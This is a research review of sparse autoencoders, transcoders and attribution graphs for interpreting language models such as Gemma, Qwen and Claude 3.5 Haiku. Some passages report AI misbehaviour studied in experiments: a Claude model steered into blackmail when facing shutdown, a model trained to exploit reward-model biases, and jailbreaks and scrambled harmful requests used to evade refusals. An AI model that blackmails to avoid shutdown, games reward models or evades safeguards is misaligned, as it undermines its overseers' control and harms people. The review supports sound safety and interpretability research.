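Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, as well as transcoders. Most dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and a few for the residual stream have a million. Cross-layer transcoders exist only for the two smallest models, because their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers.

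The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. The dictionaries have between 32,000 and 128,000 features and describe only the residual stream. All but one come from base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for the assistant versions of Qwen3, and lists an earlier suite, Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B.

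Public dictionaries for every layer therefore exist for models of up to 35 billion parameters. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) covers models up to Llama 3.1 70B, but its dictionary for that model is limited to one layer and 32,768 features. Developers have also trained SAEs on their own closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*), but newer models have long since overtaken both.

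### What the reconstruction leaves out

Paulo and Belrose describe a hope that SAEs would list all the features in a model, so that developers could check, for example, that it will never lie. This would require the features to be the model's own units, not just a convenient description of its activations. If they are, replacing an activation with its reconstruction should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A larger dictionary or a second training run should produce the same features, and those features should do better than random directions. Changing a feature should affect the behaviour that its label suggests.

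The usual measure of reconstruction is the share of variance in the activations that the SAE fails to explain. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, reports shares of 6 to 22 percent for public dictionaries on two small Pythia models. Even a tiny share can be misleading, because transformers produce extremely large values at a few token positions, and in some models these values put nearly all the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs that direction well leaves little variance unexplained, even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

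Suppose 99.9 percent of the variance lies along that direction, and the SAE reconstructs that part perfectly but misses a third of the rest. It then misses a third of 0.1 percent, or about 0.03 percent, of the total variance. Delisle and Tan found similar numbers in Qwen-2.5-7B, where their SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction. Across the models they tested, the SAEs missed between 12 and 33 percent of the variance outside that direction.

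The problem affects some public dictionaries too. For the typical Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, the unexplained share outside the main direction was about 2.1 times the overall figure. For Qwen-Scope it was about 99 times, but the Qwen Team had excluded activations with extreme values from training. When Delisle and Tan also excluded such activations, about 0.8 percent of the total, the gap almost disappeared. The Qwen-Scope dictionaries are much better than the raw comparison suggests, except at positions with extreme values.

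A more direct test puts the reconstruction back into the model and measures how much worse the model predicts text. McDougall and colleagues found that this did more damage in the residual stream than at the attention or MLP outputs, although the unexplained variance was roughly the same in all three places. Evidently, the missing part can matter more than its size suggests. For some dictionaries, they therefore added a final stage of training that also penalises changes in the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan instead set the dominant direction aside, trained the SAE on the rest, and added the direction back afterwards, which reduced the damage by up to 44 percent.

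### Splitting and absorption

A general feature in a small dictionary often breaks up into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. Paulo and Belrose also cite work in which another SAE broke individual SAE features down into more specific ones. If a dictionary listed the model's own units, making it larger would add missing features without changing the existing ones. Because features split instead, no dictionary size is obviously the right one.

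In feature absorption, a general feature stops activating on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should activate on "lion", but if the "lion" feature's direction also includes the first-letter information, that feature is enough by itself, and the sparsity penalty favors using one feature instead of two. The L feature then doesn't activate on "lion" but still looks correct on most other words. Someone who ablates it to test whether the model uses first letters will miss the exceptions, and a safety monitor built on a feature with similar gaps would also miss cases.

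One response to feature splitting is the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the activation from only the first part of its feature list, and also from progressively longer parts that include it. This encourages general features to stay general. Gemma Scope 2 uses this kind of training, but McDougall and colleagues still list whether it resolves splitting as an open question.

### Different runs find different features

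Researchers can retrain an SAE from different random starting weights and compare the features it learns. Paulo and Belrose paired up the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. Only 30 percent of features were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent in a smaller dictionary for Pythia-160M. With nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35 percent of a run's features still appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear labels, so a single run probably misses features that people would find meaningful.

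The disagreement may matter less than it appears to from these figures. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, although the individual features differed. An explanation that refers to the whole region might therefore hold across runs, but one that depends on a particular unstable feature would not.

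Delisle and Tan found an exception for features selected by a common method, ablating each one and keeping those that do the most damage. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The cause was again the dominant direction, which an SAE can build from many different combinations of features. These features make up only about 1 percent of the dictionary, so Gerasimov and colleagues could still find that stable features matter more overall.

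Excluding the affected features from the ranking raised the share of the top 50 that recurred to between 77.5 and 96 percent. An L1 penalty also solved most of the problem, and two Gemma 2 models hardly had it. Delisle and Tan trained on only 5 million tokens, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases agreement, so large public dictionaries may be more stable. Gemma Scope 2 includes some dictionaries trained from several seeds, so others can check this.

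### Comparison with random features

Recurring features could still be the wrong ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations built from known directions. The researchers generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each activation, using some directions far more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the TopK SAE recovered 43 percent. Finding the true features may be easier or harder in real models, but good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found them.

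They then compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with versions in which some parts stayed random. In the version that came closest, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The headline results were:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict when features activate | 0.90 | 0.87 |
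| Detecting a concept with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the closest to a test of causal faithfulness. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The partly random SAE was as good at this as the trained one.

The directions in this baseline were only partly random, however. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36 percent of a direction's squared length free to change, and the encoder could learn without any such limit. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6, so training does find something that random directions lack. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. But a developer who cites a good label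 or a successful edit as proof of a real feature should first show that a similar random baseline does worse.

### Which features change behaviour

Steering with SAE features can work very well. In 2024, Anthropic briefly offered a version of Claude in which it had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The Qwen Team found a strongly active feature for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got an answer entirely in English. The paper treats this as an explanation of the error, but it is better evidence that the feature can be used to control the output language. Suppressing almost any direction that promotes Chinese words might have had the same effect, and the example doesn't test this.

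In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used public dictionaries on five models with up to 9 billion parameters. They ablated the features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after written reasoning, and the probability of the answer fell. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen active features, which had almost no effect. The answers therefore depend on something the shared features capture. But the researchers used only questions on which both methods gave the same answer, so these features may largely represent the answer itself rather than the steps that led to it.

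Other attempts have failed. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of the 50 features ranked most important. Success also required the preference to stay the same when only a noun other than the subject changed. With the usual ranking, the success rate was 0 percent on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding features aligned with the dominant direction raised it to 9, 32 and 4 percent, respectively. On Gemma 2 2B, it was about 64 percent either way. Grammatical number is a simple concept, so the low figures are discouraging.

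The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives one reason why steering is so unpredictable. When a model answers "Green" to a question about the colour of grass, two active features both look like "green", as they respond to similar text and promote similar words. Inhibiting the first changes the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the second does nothing, because the two affect different later features. The first connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The second connects to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages, and inhibiting it does change the answer when the question asks for the code for green.

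Anthropic then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one in each group that could change the answer to a given prompt, and asked its model Opus 4.7 to rank them. A perfect ranking would score 0, and guessing would average 0.5. When the model saw only the text that activates each feature, which is the most common basis for labelling features, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance at picking out the one with a causal effect. Adding the words that each feature promotes and its downstream connections improved the score to 0.355. The sample is small, and Anthropic describes these findings as preliminary.

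The same problem arises with behaviour that matters for safety. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it faces shutdown and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. It normally refuses. Anthropic turned up several features related to desperation, and only one made the model resort to blackmail. It was the one whose downstream connections suggested acting on desperation instead of talking about it. The experiment shows that the feature can cause blackmail, but not that it would be the cause if the model blackmailed someone without steering.

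### Google DeepMind's negative results and the replies

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting prompts in which the user wants help doing harm. They used Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training examples. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as a word count. A further 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training set. The researchers expected SAE features to do especially well on these, because a classifier based on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

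Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the model's activations generalized better than the SAE probes. It scored above 0.999 on the new examples, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A probe using the best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes using about 20 features fit it and did well on similar examples, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

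The SAE failed to capture some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activation when tested on familiar kinds of examples, but 0.048 lower on the new ones. An SAE can therefore appear to lose almost nothing on familiar data while discarding information that matters on other data.

A broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), found that adding SAE probes to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results under difficult conditions. The DeepMind team gave SAE research less priority after these and other disappointing results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a wider shift in the team's work, from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific problems with the simplest method that works.

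The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the probing experiments test the wrong thing. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, because a linear probe is trained on labelled examples of exactly the concept the researchers want, while an SAE is trained without labels. Another commenter added that the model may represent harmful intent slightly differently from how the benchmark defines it. An SAE that had found the model's version would do worse than the probe on the benchmark but better at predicting the model's behaviour. On this view, predicting whether the model refuses would be a fairer test.

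These are good objections to treating the experiment as a test of whether SAE features are the model's own units. They are a less persuasive defence of SAEs as a safety tool, since developers need to detect harmful intent as people understand it. The DeepMind researchers also replied that they changed priorities because of many results, and that a really powerful method should have produced more clear successes by then.

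Marks argues that interpretability in general, not just SAEs, is mostly valuable for overseeing what a model does internally when nobody has data that isolates the problem. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's professions, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks concedes that the task was easier than it had seemed. The argument still applies to problems that no word list can capture, but demonstrating it would take a harder task.

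In the same exchange, another participant compared SAEs to clustering methods, which can be useful without revealing the "true" directions a model uses. Marks largely agreed, and said that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, approximate interpretability should already be useful. Smith and colleagues had one such success, when an SAE feature for question marks showed them that only the harmless prompts in their data contained questions. This flaw would have let a probe succeed for the wrong reason.

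Anthropic uses SAEs in a similar way, to search transcripts of worrying behaviour for features worth investigating. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. In one case, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the new features as a description of a turn 77 percent of the time, but they were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74 percent accuracy against 95 percent for the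 ordinary features.

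## Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

To explain an output, researchers need to know which features are active and how one leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing these links on a single prompt and drawing them as an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and tests it mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. Haiku was the lightweight model in Anthropic's range, but unlike most of the models discussed so far, it was a frontier model at the time and a commercial product.

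### From a transcoder to a graph

The method starts with training a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the transcoder computes

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

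Here a^ℓ holds the activations of the features that read from layer ℓ, and ŷ^ℓ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output at that layer. Training minimises the error in these estimates over all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, and the one for Haiku has 30 million.

The graphs have shorter paths when features can write to several layers. Models often strengthen the same information over many layers, and a single-layer transcoder needs a new feature at every step. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these features, and the average path from the prompt to the answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

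Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's estimate gives a replacement model. This model is easier to interpret than the original, but its errors build up from layer to layer and often change the output. To explain a specific prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model, which adds back the exact difference between each MLP's real output and its estimate as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the activations at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

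With attention fixed, a single number can describe the direct influence of one feature on another. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J^ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s^ℓ is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction the target reads. J^ℓ combines all the routes from layer ℓ to the target through the fixed attention heads and the residual stream. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. An edge is the source's activation multiplied by how strongly its output, once it reaches the target, points in the direction that activates the target.

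A feature's score is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a source has an activation of 2 and its weight to a target feature is 0.4. The edge between them is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the target's other incoming edges add up to 0.5, its score is 1.3. If the threshold is 1, the target is active.

The graph also has nodes for the tokens in the prompt, the possible outputs and the error terms. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no incoming edges, because the transcoder cannot capture what produces them.

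Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They estimate each node's influence on the output by adding up every direct and indirect path, then remove the nodes and edges that matter least. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Pruning lowers the graph's completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens instead of error terms. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70, while a setting that pruned less kept 236 and scored 0.87.

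The researchers then group similar features by hand. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym, so the researchers treat the three features as one unit.

To test a graph, the researchers change a group of features in the original model, usually by multiplying their activations by a negative number. They hold the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers at the altered values and let the model compute the rest. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, this nearly guarantees the predicted effect on any feature directly connected to the altered ones, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. Effects further along, especially on the output, provide the informative test of the graph.

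### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The graph shows two main kinds of path to this answer. On the approximate-sum path, features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates another for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which promotes answers ending in 5. The paths meet late in the model, and 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

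Ameisen and colleagues call the "6 + 9" unit a lookup-table feature because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Some intermediate step of this kind is unavoidable, because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold, a feature's score is the sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so its scores on 1+4 and 2+3 must add up to the same total as its scores on 1+3 and 2+4. A feature with positive scores on both 1+4 and 2+3 would therefore also have a positive score on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, neither of which equals 5.

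The researchers tested the paths by suppressing features on each. Suppressing the features for either last digit, 6 or 9, shut down the last-digit path but left the "near 92" features mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number shut down the approximate-sum path without affecting the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

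The effects on the answer were less predictable. With the final 6 suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that only the last digit would change, but not what the new digit would be.

Addition is also a rare case in which researchers can check a feature's label against every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues plotted feature activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots exposed mistakes in their earlier labels. For example, they had mistaken a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents sums ending in 5, based on examples of text alone.

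The "6 + 9" feature is also active outside arithmetic. One text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year, 1995. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so its last digit again comes from 6 + 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as expected. This result makes it much more likely that the feature contributes to addition in general, rather than being a convenient description of one prompt.

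The graph has no separate step for carrying a one, but when asked how it got 95, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. No method in the MIB benchmark could reliably locate a carried one in Llama-3.1 8B. Perhaps Llama also combines an approximate sum with a last digit, though the two models may well add differently.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, whom Ameisen and colleagues cite, explain addition differently. They found that numbers in language models lie on repeating patterns, and argued that models add them by a method resembling the movement of clock hands. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors warn in a joint report by several laboratories that transcoders can "shatter" such geometry, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its arrangement. A smooth curve may then appear in an attribution graph as many separate lookup-table features.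 Ameisen and colleagues think the two explanations describe essentially the same method. The interventions on 36+59 cannot distinguish between them, since both predict that the last digit and the approximate size can change separately.

### A capital city, a rhyme and a hidden bias

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows both two-step reasoning through Texas and a memorised link between the two cities. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin", but "Dallas" also has direct positive edges to "Austin".

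To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The "Texas" features behave like a variable that can take other values. However, substituting places other than US states sometimes required much stronger changes. The experiment also does not show how much of the original answer came from the shortcut. Later experiments on Claude models test such intermediate steps more widely.

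Another graph concerned a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second line, written by Haiku, ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". The same kind of change at other positions had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added features for either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the chosen word 70 percent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder misses some plans.

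Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that had been deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such bias favours adding chocolate to recipes. Asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for reward-model biases changed the answer to "vegetables". The graph showed that these features contributed quite weakly and that ordinary recipe features promoted chocolate more strongly, which the intervention alone would not have revealed. Training had apparently also built the preference directly into how the model handled recipes.

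### How well the graphs predict interventions

These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues, who built the method, informally estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues also report more systematic tests, most of them on the 18-layer model:

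| What they measured | Result | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| How often the replacement model's top next token matches the original's | 50 percent | 18-layer model, on prompts that it completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | 21.7 percent | Haiku, with 30 million features |
| Rank correlation between influence in the graph and the effect of ablation | 0.72 | Pairs of features on 20 prompts |
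| Similarity in direction between predicted and actual changes | About 0.8 | 18-layer model, one layer after a change |
| Normalised squared error in predicted changes | About 0.4 | 18-layer model, one layer after a change |

The 50 percent figure is for the full replacement model, without error terms. The researchers left out the easiest tokens, so the match on ordinary text might be higher. They also left out every token the original model got wrong, so the figure does not show whether the replacement makes the same mistakes. The 18-layer model had a lower reconstruction error, 11.5 percent, even though its transcoder used an average of only 88 features per token, compared with 235 for Haiku.

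A rank correlation of 0.72 means that the features with the most influence in a graph were usually the ones whose ablation had the largest effect on later features. Graphs are therefore a good guide to which features to investigate. However, the comparison ignored whether each effect was positive or negative, and it included some direct effects, which were likely to match because of how the experiment was designed.

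The last two rows of the table come from a harder test. The researchers made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the effects in later layers. A similarity of 1 means the effects pointed in the same direction, and 0 means they were unrelated. At a similarity of 0.8, the squared error can be no lower than 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, whatever the size of the effect. The error one layer later was about 0.4, which is close to that limit, so most of it came from the direction of the effect rather than its size.

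The predictions got much worse further along, as their direction gradually drifted from that of the real effect and their size could become wildly wrong. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but their predictions had bigger errors in size and showed signs of slightly worse direction. These errors are a serious limitation because an explanation of reasoning usually involves a chain of steps over many layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level".

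The claim that a particular group of features matters is therefore easier to defend than the claim that a graph explains the whole behaviour on a prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also write that if an audit with attribution graphs found nothing wrong, this would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, since the method could easily have missed a problem.

### Where the graphs fail

The most common failure in some kinds of task comes from freezing attention. For example, when the model has to choose the year World War II ended and 1945 is option B, the graph for the answer "B" shows that features for the letter B in the question promote the letter B in the answer. It doesn't show the interesting part of the computation, which is why the model attended to that option instead of the other two. Ameisen and colleagues found three "correct answer" features by hand and showed with interventions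 that they were important, but the graph had not revealed their role.

Error nodes can hide even more of the computation. In one example, Haiku refuses a request for a program that searches for passwords, although the user has scrambled the spelling and capital letters to disguise it. The graph contains features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. The transcoder probably does badly on these words because such text is unusual. Attackers often use unusual text, so a safety method needs to work on it.

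The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature can matter because something has switched it off. In Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer a question are active by default. When the question is about a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress these default features, so a graph of the answer omits them. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method works if researchers already suspect what is missing, but they cannot inspect tens of millions of inactive features on every prompt.

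A different problem is that the researchers grouped features by hand, using their own judgement, because clustering algorithms did not produce groups that suited every explanation. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them. The group labelled "say 'during'" in a diagram is a set of narrower features that varies from prompt to prompt. The researchers chose the groups for the Haiku studies before measuring the interventions, which guards against picking whichever groups happen to work. But in many experiments they tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they often set features to strengths well outside their usual range. A successful intervention on a group is therefore weaker evidence than if the graph had specified the exact features, layer and strength in advance.

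A cross-layer transcoder can represent a computation in fewer steps than the model uses. In the Copenhagen example, the single-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark alternately strengthening each other. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated features, which hid this interaction. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small, hand-built logic network that computes its answer in two steps. The transcoder reproduced the network's answers with features that wrote directly to the output, so the second step appeared not to depend on the first.

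The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because, once an early feature is active, having it write to later layers as well adds little to the penalty. Nobody knows how common the problem is in large models, but it is a reason to test apparent intermediate steps directly and to be cautious about concluding from a graph that a model skipped a step.

### Tracing attention

Anthropic returned to the attention problem in July 2025. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it could attend to, and gives each pair a score. If x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions, the score is

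score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where W is a fixed matrix for that head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, rewrite each residual stream as a sum of features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for every pair of features. A large positive term means that a feature at the current position and a feature at the other position together draw the head's attention.

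They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph. This is difficult with cross-layer transcoders, because information can pass through many sequences of heads between two distant layers. The researchers instead train a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. However, edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only for inputs close to the prompt under study.

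In the new graphs for the World War II question, certain heads responded to "correct answer" features on the words for 1945, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features on option B and added them to option A or C, the model's answer changed. The new graphs fill in the step that the earlier graph skipped. But the researchers could not fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from the question.

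In another example, Haiku answers whether it is true that a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and others did so when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads reversed their behaviour and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished true sums, such as 18+5=23, from false ones, such as 18+6=23. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Few people would have guessed the mechanism they found, which is a point in favour of a method that does not start from a hypothesis.

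The attention method also has gaps. Heads divide a limited amount of attention among all positions, so a full explanation must also cover why a head did not attend to the alternatives, and researchers still have to search for those reasons by hand. Backup heads are another problem. To stop Haiku from copying a name from earlier in a text, Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3 and 10 percent of its heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

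A head's role on one prompt can also be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined how the head that selects multiple-choice answers behaves on a broad range of text. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to copy whatever earlier content the model has marked as relevant, but the researchers could not state this precisely enough to test it on every example.

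Another head links the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The features suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Even a good explanation of individual prompts had not shown them which years the head links.

They predicted the behaviour of a third head more successfully. This head attends from a country to places outside it. In 185 sentences that listed four cities in a country and one foreign city, the head attended most to the foreign city 98 percent of the time. But this rule accounted for only part of the head's behaviour on ordinary text.

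Researchers outside Anthropic have worked on the same problem with different tools. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the small set of directions through which earlier parts of a model cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds similar directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, and splits each attention score into the contributions of those directions. Both methods analyze attention directly and don't need a complete dictionary of features.

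### Features that switch on or off

An edge describes the influence of one feature on another in the original run. An intervention can change which features are active, and then the edges may no longer apply. In the earlier numerical example, a target feature had a score of 1.3 and a threshold of 1. Ablating the source lowers the score by 0.8 to 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the target switches off. Its activation falls by 1.3, but the graph predicts a fall of 0.8. The graph also omits any feature that the intervention switches on.

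Li tested five public pairs of sparse autoencoders for small Pythia models, each pair covering two neighbouring layers. The autoencoders used the TopK rule, which keeps only the highest-scoring features. Ablating one feature changed which features were kept in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Features that entered or left this set accounted for an average of 73 to 84 percent of the change in activations, measured by squared size.

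Li's remedy, the margin graph, uses the edges to predict every feature's new score and then reapplies the selection rule. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

The margin graph was more accurate than the ordinary one but worse at predicting the model's output. Li inserted the predicted feature activations into the model and measured its preference between singular and plural verbs. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the ordinary one. The margin graph did worse than predicting no change, which gave an error of 0.237.

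The likely reason is that the reconstruction jumps when one feature replaces another in the selection, even if the underlying activation has barely moved. In the full model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test held that error at its original value, as the local replacement model also does, so nothing cancelled the excess. The ordinary graph came closer to the right output partly because it ignored the jumps.

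These results may not apply to Haiku's graphs. Li tested sparse autoencoders on models with at most 160 million parameters, and the output test covered one task and one pair of layers. The results also depend on the selection rule. In a pair of autoencoders whose features fade smoothly to zero, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5 percent of the change, and the ordinary graph's error was 0.075. Anthropic's transcoder uses a threshold, so its features can also switch on or off abruptly, but Li did not measure how often they do.

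The joint report by several laboratories describes a similarly surprising result from training a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The predictions improved, but the graphs explained slightly less of the computation, with the replacement score falling from 0.723 to 0.705. Matching the features, matching the output and tracing the computation are evidently separate goals, and progress on one can set back another.

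### Graphs for open models

For that joint report, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reproduced many of the original findings on open models, including Gemma 2 2B, a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and Qwen3 4B. They found the graphs generally sensible, though some parts were uninterpretable and others were missing. In many cases, error nodes blocked the important paths, as they had in Haiku. The mechanisms were also often less interesting than Haiku's because the models were smaller. By the time of the report, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the public website Neuronpedia.

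In 2026, outside researchers extended the tools and applied them to more models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders. In *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Harrasse report using the library to train a transcoder with 1.5 million features, spread over eight processors, for Llama 3.2 1B.

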